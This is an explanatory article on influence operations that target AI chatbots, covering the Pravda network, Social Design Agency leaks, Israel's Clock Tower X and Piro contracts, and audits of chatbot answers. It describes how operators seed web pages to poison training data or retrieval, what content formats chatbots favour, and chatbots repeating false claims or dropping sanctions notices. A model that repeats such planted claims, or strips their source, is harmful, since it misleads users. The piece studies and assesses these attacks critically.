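# Information warfare through AI systems: how adversaries try to shape what generative models say

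## What does it mean to target an AI model instead of an audience?

Information warfare is the use of information as a weapon against an adversary. Its main instrument is the influence operation, an organised effort, often with its source hidden, to change what a population believes or does. Governments have used newspapers, radio stations, front organisations and social media accounts to put their messages in front of people. In the last few years, researchers have begun to describe operations that target the AI systems people consult instead. If a chatbot or an AI search summary gives a government's message as its own answer, the message reaches users who never visit a site the government runs.

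The message need not be false, since a state broadcaster can serve its government by choosing which true things to report. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) uses a narrower concept, "information manipulation", which requires a coordinated campaign, false or consciously distorted information, and a political intention to cause harm. Many of the best-known cases fit that definition.

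A false story from February 2025 shows how a published claim can reach an AI model's answer. On 19 February, Donald Trump called Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, a "dictator" on Truth Social, the social network Trump owns. The next day, posts on X and Threads claimed that Zelenskyy had retaliated by blocking the network in Ukraine. Cranford (2025), in *No, Zelenskyy did not ban Truth Social in Ukraine*, established that Truth Social had never operated there, and a spokesperson for the network told Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, that the reports were false. The earliest version Cranford could find came from RT, a Russian state-funded broadcaster. Two other Russian state outlets, Sputnik and RIA Novosti, ran the story the same day.

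Two weeks later NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. One of its questions was "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?" Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* reports that six of the ten repeated the ban as fact and often cited the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that republish Russian state media. One answer added that Zelenskyy had reacted to posts criticising him.

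The question presupposed the ban, which can lead a model to accept it. The rumour also spread widely among people, so the case isn't evidence that anyone wrote it for machines. Alongside the audit, NewsGuard launched a service to protect AI companies from foreign influence operations, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Still, the claim got from a state broadcaster to a chatbot's answer in about a fortnight, and when the answers cited a source, it was often a republishing site that few users would recognise. This is information laundering, in which a claim passes through intermediaries until its original source is no longer visible. Respectable sites can also be intermediaries. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documented links to Pravda sites among the sources of Wikipedia articles, where a reader or a machine may treat them as ordinary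 references.

### How a chatbot makes an answer

The core of a chatbot is a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Anyone who wants to change an answer therefore has to change either the probabilities or the words so far.

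The probabilities come from training. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses text gathered mostly from the web. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, then remove duplicates and pages that score badly on quality. This produces a base model, which continues any text it receives but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on judgements of which answers are better. A model can pick up a false story in pretraining and still learn in post-training to correct people who ask about it. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, and the weights then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again.

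The words so far include more than the user typed. A conversation opens with instructions from the provider, which the user normally does not see. Most current chatbots can also use retrieval, which means fetching web pages or documents when someone asks a question and giving them to the model to answer from. The system searches for pages that match the question, adds their text to the prompt, and the model writes its answer with that text in view. In shorthand, the model computes

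P(answer | instructions, retrieved documents, question)

with the weights held fixed. An adversary can try to alter the weights by getting text into the training data, or alter the documents by getting pages into search results. An adversary who runs the system, or breaks into it, can change any of the terms, including the instructions.

Retrieval lets an operator use a two-week-old rumour to influence a model's answers. *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) reports that ChatGPT went from training data that stopped before 2021 to live web search within a year. Before that change, an operator would have had to wait for a new model.

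A chatbot's citations are less dependable than they look. Sadeddine and colleagues note that a chatbot may cite a page that merely cites the original source, attach an invented claim to a real source, or invent the source. In the first case, the chatbot launders information without any help from an adversary.

Press coverage often conflates training and retrieval. Summarizing the NewsGuard audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the Pravda network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. A day later, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the articles had entered the bots' training data. The dates make it very unlikely that the chatbots learned the Truth Social rumour in pretraining, because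 months usually pass between the end of a model's training text and its release. Chatbots that cited Pravda articles had retrieved them, while any that cited nothing may have accepted the premise of the question.

A provider can block an offending site at the moment of answering, but text that has shaped a model's weights stays in effect until an expensive retraining, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. The second claim may be overstated, since post-training can change how a model handles a topic, but blocking a site still doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

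### Five steps from publication to belief

An operation has to succeed at five steps, whether it works through training or retrieval. The operator must publish the material, and a crawler or search engine must collect it. The material must then pass the developer's filters or rank high enough in search, appear in the answer, and persuade the user. A piece of text that fails at any step won't achieve its purpose, which is one reason operators publish so much.

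Publishing is the easy part. The Pravda network put out 3.6 million articles in 2024, by Sadeghi and Blachez's count.

Whether crawlers can collect a site's articles depends on details of its web design. DFRLab found that the English-language Pravda site offers crawlers a sitemap, a directory of its pages that lets them gather the whole site quickly. Common Crawl held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names, runs sites that load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, so it saved empty pages. Apparently the firms had not planned for crawlers, or at least not for Common Crawl's.

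Forty thousand articles is very few compared with the roughly two billion pages in a single monthly release of Common Crawl. DFRLab predicts that such a concentration of propaganda will "almost certainly" skew future models, but the archive counts alone are not enough to confirm this.

Filtering is harder to observe, because developers seldom publish their training data. DFRLab tested for it by giving a model the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model was Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has only been pretrained, on text up to December 2023. It completed a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The same test recovered nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger,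 although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

DFRLab conclude that a page's presence in the archive does not guarantee that a model was trained on it. The RT result is strong evidence that Llama trained on that article, but Llama's failure to reproduce text from Reliable Russian News is weaker evidence that Meta filtered the site out. Models reproduce only a small part of their training text verbatim, and they do so far more readily when the text occurs many times, so Llama could have trained on those pages without being able to recite them. Some developers do filter deliberately. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports removing sites under EU sanctions, including Pravda's, before training. In retrieval, ranking acts as the filter, because the model receives only the few pages that the search system selects.

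A model may retrieve a planted page and still contradict it. Researchers also face the converse problem that an answer may match a planted claim for some other reason. In March 2026 fake videos circulated in which the metal singers Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth criticised Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Months later, *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) tested four chatbots with a neutral question about whether internationally known artists had criticised Pashinyan, asked twice in each of three languages. Eleven of the 24 answers were yes. The paper treats this as a trace of the fake videos, which may be right. But the artists named in the answers it quotes were different people, such as the Armenian-American singer Serj Tankian, and it found no such criticism from them either. A model could have produced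 those names as plausible critics of an Armenian politician without ever encountering the videos.

Tests of chatbots don't measure belief, because no users take part. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates public exposure instead, putting it at 500,000 or more Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the European Union. For each country, the group multiplied the population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, the share of searches that concern Ukraine, the number of answers per visit, and the share of answers with Russian influence. Each factor is rough. For instance, the calculation treats the number of people who use chatbots for news as the number of monthly visits. Even a precise total would measure only exposure, not how many of those users changed their minds.

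Every question about these operations concerns one or more of the five steps. Studies of web search examine collection and ranking, and audits examine what appears in answers. Research on training data examines what survives filtering and whether it alters the model, while poisoning experiments estimate how much an operator would have to publish. Persuasion studies examine the effect on people's beliefs. A defence can interrupt the process at any step, with different trade-offs at each. An adversary who controls the system itself, however, can skip the earlier steps and change the answers directly.

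### Writing with AI, writing for AI, and ordinary state media

The label "AI propaganda" covers three largely unrelated activities: using AI to write propaganda for people, aiming propaganda at AI systems, and publishing state media that unintentionally ends up in models.

The first is the oldest and best documented. Influence networks linked to China and Russia have used AI tools since at least 2022, according to Hanhijärvi. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that it had banned accounts belonging to two influence operations. The Russian one set up a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes forged leaks and scripts for fake audio recordings. But the operators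 mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

In one of those reports, the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one event, a Polish outlet covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. OpenAI rated the operation five on an impact scale, the second-highest level and the highest it had yet given. But OpenAI could not corroborate all of the operators' claims, and CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* adds that the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents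 they could take credit for.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen real outlets. They also wrote batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI rated the articles a four and the comments a two. The model was equally available for both tasks, so the difference came from the established outlets' existing readers.

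Both operations used AI as a tool, and their targets were teachers, editors, politicians and the public. OpenAI said the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The boundary between targeting people and targeting models can blur afterwards, because crawlers and search engines can also collect articles on the sites of real outlets.

Targeting an AI model means publishing material in bulk in the hope that models will train on it or retrieve it, a practice the American Sunlight Project named LLM grooming in February 2025. The group inferred this aim partly from the Pravda sites, which were so awkward to use that people seemed an unlikely audience. That evidence is circumstantial, since bad web design has other explanations. Propagandists have also stated the intent themselves. John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Moscow, told Russian officials at a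 conference in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His boast shows that the idea was in circulation, but not who acted on it.

Data poisoning, a narrower term from computer security, means deliberately placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. DFRLab uses "AI poisoning" and "LLM grooming" more or less interchangeably, which blurs the distinction between planting text in training data and planting it on pages that a chatbot retrieves. A retrieved page can distort an answer without changing the model.

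The RT article about laboratories belongs in neither category. RT published it in January 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and could not search the web, and the obvious audience was human. A press release from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, belongs in neither category for the same reason. It promoted a documentary on the Iraq War around the time of an American summit on democracy in March 2023, and Llama could reproduce it almost verbatim too. State media is a large and freely available part of the web, so developers who collect text from the web also collect state media. A study in *Nature* has examined the effects on models.

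An audit of a chatbot's answers cannot show whether a publisher targeted the model deliberately. A repeated Kremlin claim looks the same whether someone planted it for machines or RT wrote it for its viewers. To show intent, researchers need evidence about the publisher, such as internal documents or site design. The two cases also call for different remedies. Few people would object if a developer dropped a network of spam sites, but dropping a country's main broadcasters would also remove the record of what its government says.

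### Before 2024

People manipulated search engines long before chatbots existed. In 2003 bloggers linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography until Google returned it as the top result for that phrase. They changed the page's ranking without changing its text. Commercial search-engine optimisation also targets rankings. A newer, related practice, generative engine optimisation, involves writing and placing web content so that AI systems will cite or repeat it.

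In 2018, Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft and the researcher danah boyd used the term data void for a topic on which reliable sources have published so little that poor sources dominate search results. Searches on such topics are easier to capture. Breaking news creates data voids, and so do made-up stories. On 20 February 2025, no reliable outlet had written about a ban on Truth Social in Ukraine, because there was no ban. But two fact-checks were online before NewsGuard published its audit, so a shortage of good sources may not fully explain the answers.

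Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual early example of an attack on a model. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users fed it racist and abusive messages until it produced similar ones. Some of the worst output came from users simply telling Tay to repeat what they wrote, but Tay also adapted to its conversations, so the public supplied some of its training data. The weights of today's chatbots do not change with each conversation, so an outsider has to influence these chatbots through material on the web.

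Researchers studying language models and influence operations were at first mostly worried about models being used to write propaganda. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) examined how models might make propaganda cheaper to write, more persuasive and harder to detect. It also discussed planting data on the web for models to train on, but as a defence that developers could use to make a model's output recognisable later. The first audits of chatbots on the war in Ukraine examined the answers chatbots gave. *LLMs as information warriors?* compared Google's Bard (later Gemini), Bing Copilot and Perplexity in 2023 and 2024 on how accurate they were about common Russian disinformation and how they presented the Kremlin's view.

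### Why aim at the model?

Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told KQED in 2024 that AI helped propagandists produce and translate more content but did not solve their main difficulty, which was finding a credible way to distribute it. The poorly received Iranian comments of 2026 fit that diagnosis. An answer engine can distribute content to an audience it already has. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its recap of its September 2026 developer conference.

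An AI model's answer also removes cues that readers use to judge a source. Someone who opens RT's website can see that it is RT. The think tank Demos tested how much of this context survives by giving five models prompts based on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation is a fake human rights organisation, founded by the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and now under EU and US sanctions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that in 30.9% of the responses, the model addressed the topic and gave no sign that the source was under sanctions. Mistral's model, for example, backed a claim about cryptocurrency mining by Zelenskyy and cited the foundation's "investigation". Mistral replied that the study had used a raw model rather than its finished product, and OpenAI said its model was retired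 and available only to developers. These are fair objections to using the percentages as a guide to what the public sees. They matter less to the underlying problem, because any system that summarises a source can leave out who the source is.

Influencing a chatbot is less valuable to an operator than the size of its audience suggests. Unlike a broadcast, a chatbot's answer changes with the wording and language of the question, and often between two identical requests, so getting a claim into one answer does not get it into all of them. Having many users on one system also helps defenders, because a provider that blocks a site from retrieval does so for all of its users at once.

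## Who is trying to shape what AI models say?

The Pravda network, whose first sites went online almost a decade before ChatGPT, is the actor most often suspected. In 2023 VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, found a French-language site called pravda-fr.com and used its technical features to identify others. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) described 193 sites on the same infrastructure. The sites have no connection to the Russian newspapers called *Pravda*, which is Russian for "the truth".

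### How the Pravda network grew

The 147 sites in the oldest group are named after Russian and Ukrainian places and mostly published harmless local news about sport, festivals and official events. In April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the operators began adding sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine. They added 41, some for cities near the front. In June 2023 they launched five more, in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English, for countries that supported Ukraine.

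Software fills the sites with posts copied from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translates them where necessary. None of the sites does any reporting, and almost the only editorial work is choosing which channels to copy for which country. In less than three months in 2023, the five western sites published 152,464 articles, apparently with little checking. One French article gave the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column".

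The second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) identified the builder as TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol, in Russian-annexed Crimea. TigerWeb's logo appeared at the bottom of archived versions of the older sites. The company's head, Yevgeny Shevchenko, had run news sites since at least 2013, and in 2015 and 2016 he worked for Krymtechnologii, a company under Crimea's information ministry.

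VIGINUM could not establish who pays TigerWeb. It suspected the company is a contractor, partly because its sites share technical features with those of Inforos, a network the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence. TigerWeb and Inforos also largely stopped creating sites at the end of 2013 and resumed around the start of 2019. That could be a coincidence, since Shevchenko changed jobs in the meantime. VIGINUM said it could not confirm a direct link between the two.

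The network kept growing after it was exposed. Within weeks, fact-checkers working with the European Digital Media Observatory found that it had expanded across the European Union (EDMO, 2024). By early 2025 it had 97 distinct sites at 182 web addresses, according to the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Many of the new sites covered countries in Africa and Asia, while others focused on a language, an organisation such as NATO, or a politician such as Emmanuel Macron. A site for Syria appeared shortly after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

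The often-quoted figure of 3.6 million articles in 2024 is a projection by the American Sunlight Project, which picked ten sites at random and counted what each published over 48 hours in January or February 2025. The average was 213.4 articles per site, ranging from three on the Guinea-Bissau site to 1,112 on the Serbian-language one. The group scaled this up to 20,273 articles every two days for the whole network, or more than 3.6 million a year. NewsGuard and Meduza then presented the projection as the network's output for 2024.

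The true rate in early 2025 may have been higher, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The site for the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites combined. But the number of different stories must have been much lower, since the same text often appears on many sites.

More recently, Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, analysed hundreds of thousands of articles from the German site. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes her findings. The site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years. About 80% of its sources were Telegram channels, ranging from RT's to obscure accounts with names like "Lame Duck". Many articles showed Russia in a good light or Germany in economic collapse, and some were entirely made up.

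In June 2026 the site was publishing about 100 articles a day. Its three-year total averages more than 700 a day, so either output has fallen steeply or the two figures measure different things. Bews concluded that the articles were intended mainly for chatbots. But when NDR put 30 questions to chatbots, they cited the network for only two of them.

### Are machines the intended readers?

The American Sunlight Project proposed LLM grooming to explain why anyone would run such a large network for so few readers. The network's American site had 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. The sites linked to 67 Telegram channels, half of which had eight subscribers or fewer. The 12 X accounts that still worked had about 20 followers each, and they all followed one another.

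The sites also seemed to discourage human visitors. They had no search function, photographs and videos overlapped, and scrolling sometimes failed. RT's own website, by contrast, is easy to use. The group inferred that the most likely audience was the crawlers that collect text for search engines and language models. It described reaching them as one of three compatible motives. The other two were to flood the web with pro-Russian content and to make claims more believable by having people encounter them in several places.

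DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) explained the network's copying and translating as an effort to reach more people and get around sanctions, but by April 2026 DFRLab judged that the network was "almost certainly intended" to shape certain models' answers.

The evidence for that judgement is weaker than it looks, because much of what seems odd about the network predates chatbots. On one day in December 2013, its operators registered 25 sites at intervals of under three minutes, and in November 2018 they registered 30 in a few minutes. The American Sunlight Project points out that the first western address dates from February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. The invasion of Ukraine is a simpler explanation for that timing, since ChatGPT could not yet search the web and the operators were extending a template they already used in Russia and Ukraine.

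Search engines are a likelier original target. Shevchenko's career was in web development and search-engine optimisation, and TigerWeb advertised its skill at getting sites to the top of Google and the Russian search engine Yandex. When VIGINUM searched Google, pravda-fr.com was not among the first results for broad terms such as "France Ukraine", but it came first for the narrow query "leader palestine syndicate" in October 2023. Data voids are most common for narrow queries like this, and a human searcher would find the page just as a chatbot would.

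Chatbots find pages through search, so a site built to rank well looks much like one built for AI answers. The network's search optimisation is good evidence that its operators want crawlers to find their pages, but it doesn't show whether they had language models in mind.

Cheap automation could account for the poor design. Once the software exists, a new site needs little more than a web address and a list of channels to copy, so the operators lose almost nothing if nobody visits. They seem careless about the results. The Basque-language site carried no news about Basque communities when the American Sunlight Project looked at it, and a faulty address format for Hungary, Japan and Romania was apparently an accident. The older sites did have some readers. The five western ones averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, and the Spanish one had 55,000, which is low for a news site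 but possibly acceptable for one that costs almost nothing to run.

Mass duplication is also ambiguous evidence of intent. Many developers remove duplicate text before training, so posting one article on dozens of sites is an inefficient way to influence a model's weights. It makes more sense as a way to fill search results, or to keep Russian state media available in countries that have blocked the original sites.

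The operators may also be trying to impress whoever pays them. If TigerWeb is a contractor, it can show its client millions of articles, whether or not anyone reads them, and a map with nearly every country in Europe filled in. No contract or internal report from TigerWeb has surfaced to confirm this motive, but it would fit the behaviour of the Russian operators OpenAI banned in October 2026, who used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors.

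In January 2025, John Mark Dougan boasted to Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. No public evidence shows that he controls the Pravda network or speaks for it, though commentators often treat his boast as a statement of the network's intent. Dougan ran his own set of sites, many of which posed as local American newspapers. The closest known connection is that the wider Portal Kombat network has republished material from CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation that researchers have tied to Dougan. The Pravda sites republish almost anything pro-Russian, so this is weak evidence of who directs them.

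His remarks do show that by early 2025 a Russia-based propagandist understood the idea and thought it worth recommending to officials. He made them 19 months after the five western sites went live, so they can't explain why anyone built the sites. They could help explain the expansion that followed, if the operators or their client had the same idea.

Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election and found no rise in exposure to hostile-state sources before the vote. They attributed differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. The lack of a rise is evidence against a surge in chatbot grooming timed for that election, but it doesn't rule out grooming by the Pravda network, which publishes constantly, and the study covered all hostile-state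 sources together.

The Pravda operators probably want machines to read their pages, and they probably had search engines in mind first. It is plausible, especially since 2025, that they also want to influence chatbots, but "almost certainly" is too strong without documents from TigerWeb or its client.

### What the Social Design Agency planned

Such documents do exist for another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions. It is best known for Doppelgänger, the operation behind Reliable Russian News. Bloomberg obtained 73 of its documents, dated May 2023 to April 2026 and including project proposals, screenshots of messages and technical papers. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's investigation, describes a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany.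 Staff were to edit at least 100 items a month to influence search results and to "train" six AI platforms.

Less than two months before Armenia's parliamentary election of June 2026, the agency proposed a site that imitated Wikipedia. According to Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, the site would include invented criminal allegations against the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Other plans involved fake think tanks that would rework real academic research. Sofia Zakharova, a Kremlin communications official under EU sanctions, took part in the leaked chats.

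This is much better evidence of intent than anything known about the Pravda network, because the agency wrote down its aim. The word "train" may be imprecise. Katerina Sedova, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, described an indirect approach in which the agency fills search engines with pages that refer to each other and relies on chatbots to find them.

The documents are weaker evidence of what the agency built, because a proposal is partly a sales pitch and the 200,000 planned pages may never have existed. Bloomberg did find three Wikipedia-style sites from January 2026, which their hosting provider later blocked.

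The documents also don't show what TigerWeb wants. In late 2023, a group of 304 automated X accounts tied to Doppelgänger shared six links to Pravda articles. This suggests that the two operations had some contact, or only that Doppelgänger found Pravda's articles useful.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on Russian accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. A fake think tank does not by itself show that AI models are the target, because it can also impress journalists and politicians, which was reason enough to set one up long before chatbots existed.

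### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

The clearest statement of intent is in a contract on the public record in the United States. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work there for foreign clients to register with the Justice Department and file their agreements. On 18 September 2025, Brad Parscale, who had managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, registered a new company called Clock Tower X to work for the State of Israel through the advertising group Havas. The contract was worth $6 million and ran to the end of the year, according to Sludge (2025), a news site that covers money in politics.

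Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) reported that Clock Tower X agreed to run a campaign against antisemitism across the United States. The firm had to aim at least 80% of its material at Generation Z, through platforms such as TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and podcasts, and the campaign had to reach at least 50 million impressions a month. The work also included "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, the contract also required monthly search-engine optimisation campaigns, and the client would judge the firm partly by "sentiment movement" among the people it reached.

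The wording about GPT is clumsy. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", the type of model behind ChatGPT, and "framing results" presumably means answers that present a subject the way the client prefers. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that often criticizes American support for Israel, read the wording as a plan to influence how chatbots frame topics. Parscale later confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using websites to influence search results and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. He defended the contract and stressed that he had carried it out openly.

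Later payments were far larger, but it is unclear how much of the money was spent on influencing chatbots. Sludge (2026) reported that Israel raised the contract to $9 million in December 2025. In June 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new agreement with seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October, totaling $31.5 million and all labeled "Digital Advertising". Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the whole contract at $46.5 million. The headline is misleading if readers take that as the price of influencing chatbots, because The Intercept (2026) found that payments under the contract also went to a firm running a mass texting campaign and to advertising with a subsidiary of Salem Media, where Parscale is an executive.

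Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built the websites. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that the company's staff created nine sites with content designed to suit AI platforms, including Paxpoint, about Israel's commitment to peace, and Factsignal, about Hamas's designation as a terrorist organisation. The staff also built an imitation AI platform to test whether it drew on the sites, and found that it favoured text with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. The work continued in the summer, when the FARA register listed new material from the firm every few days.

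Some of the content is contentious. One article that Drop Site found claims that a majority of journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations. Another casts doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl whom the Israeli military killed in 2024. According to Sludge, the campaign also presented the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as the inevitable outcome of a conflict that Iran had started in 1979.

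Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using information from the sites, but the team would not share data. Independent tests gave mixed results. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas, using language from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. Drop Site asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes", and its top source was Allyvia, one of Parscale's sites. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the sites.

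Drop Site's result shows that a page from the campaign can reach an answer, but not that the page changed the answer, because Perplexity might have answered yes without it. A better test would be to ask the same question many times, with the campaign's sites available and with them blocked.

Each site carries a notice at the bottom, required by American law, that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of Israel. When Drop Site asked chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. The law was written for human readers, and it protects chatbot users only if the chatbot includes the disclosure in its answer.

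The Israeli sites are also a useful comparison for the Pravda network because their purpose is known. Most get only a few hundred visitors a month, so low traffic is at least consistent with an operation aimed at machines. But Market Brew's staff designed a few tidy sites to suit AI systems and tested whether a simulated AI system would draw on them, whereas the Pravda operators publish poorly translated copies in bulk. If Market Brew's tests are a good guide, either the Pravda operators don't know what works or influencing chatbots was never their main purpose.

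### Firms that sell influence over AI answers

Israel has also paid Piro, an American advertising firm. In the summer of 2026 Piro launched the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like a think tank and published more than 100 articles in its first month. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that every headline is a question, such as "Why Is Israel Seen as the Aggressor?", and that the articles have no named authors. 404 Media ran three of the articles through an AI-detection tool, which rated them as entirely AI-written apart from their bibliographies.

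The site includes a file called llms.txt, which offers language models a plain, easier-to-read version of its pages. Piro also sells a service it calls AI Story Optimization, a form of generative engine optimisation. "If the models don't understand your story, they'll tell someone else's," its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg wrote on LinkedIn.

Even so, the intent to influence AI models is inferred. Common Dreams notes that Piro's agreement with its client does not explicitly mention AI, and Rosenberg told Politico that the work was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, told Responsible Statecraft that the site seemed designed to reach Americans through either search engines or chatbots.

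Some website software adds an llms.txt file automatically, so the file alone would prove little. But a firm that sells influence over AI answers and then builds a site full of machine-friendly questions and answers probably has chatbots in mind. This evidence is more specific than any about the Pravda sites, but less conclusive than a contract clause. 404 Media did not report any test of whether chatbots cite the institute.

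Piro's invoices give some idea of the price. An April 2026 invoice for $900,000 included audience research, scriptwriting, production and distribution on social media, so the articles were only part of the job. A later payment of $100,000 covered two months of work.

Piro and Market Brew sell to companies as well as governments, and a political party or candidate could presumably buy the same services. Their methods are legal marketing techniques. The Israeli work is an influence operation because of its client and political purpose, and the client's name appears on every page.

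Like Dougan and the Social Design Agency, the firms have reason to exaggerate what they can do. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, was more modest than most, telling Axios that people can't persuade AI systems directly and that his company could only make a client's information more likely to be retrieved. A government that pays for such work may struggle to tell whether it had any effect, because AI answers vary so much from one request to the next.

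### China and Iran

The possible Chinese case is Glassbridge, the public relations firms whose sites Common Crawl saved as empty pages. That does not fit well with a plan to get into training data. The firms might still be targeting search engines, some of which can run the code that loads the articles.

The Iranian operators banned by OpenAI placed articles in real outlets. Those articles might influence chatbots more than anything on a Pravda site, even if the operators meant to influence only editors and readers, because a search system is more likely to rate an established outlet as reliable.

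### The actors compared

In the table, contracts and internal documents count as direct evidence of intent, and inferences from a site's design or audience count as circumstantial. Sellers' claims of success do not count as evidence of effect.

| Actor | Method | Evidence of intent to influence models | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network (TigerWeb; client unknown) | Automated copies and translations of Russian state media and Telegram posts | Circumstantial: few readers, poor usability, mass duplication. Search ranking and cheap automation could also explain these | Chatbots cited it for two of NDR's 30 questions. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no pre-election rise in exposure to hostile-state sources in Latvia |
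| John Mark Dougan | Fake news sites, separate from Pravda | Direct for the idea: his remarks in Moscow in January 2025 | None in the remarks themselves |
| Social Design Agency | Wikipedia imitations, fake think tanks and a planned 200,000 German pages | Direct: leaked plans to "train" six AI platforms | The leak mainly concerns plans; a hosting provider blocked three sites |
| Clock Tower X, for Israel | Nine websites in a factual style, with a notice of Israeli sponsorship | Direct: the contract's "GPT framing" clause and Parscale's confirmation | Mixed: Perplexity and Copilot cited the sites for Drop Site; ChatGPT cited none for Axios |
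| Piro (Hanover Institute), for Israel | AI-written articles that answer questions | Circumstantial but specific: an llms.txt file, and a firm that sells influence over AI answers | No test of chatbots in 404 Media's report |
| Glassbridge (China) | Chinese state media under other names | Weak: the sites' design kept their articles out of Common Crawl | Common Crawl saved empty pages |

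## How does propaganda reach an answer through web search?

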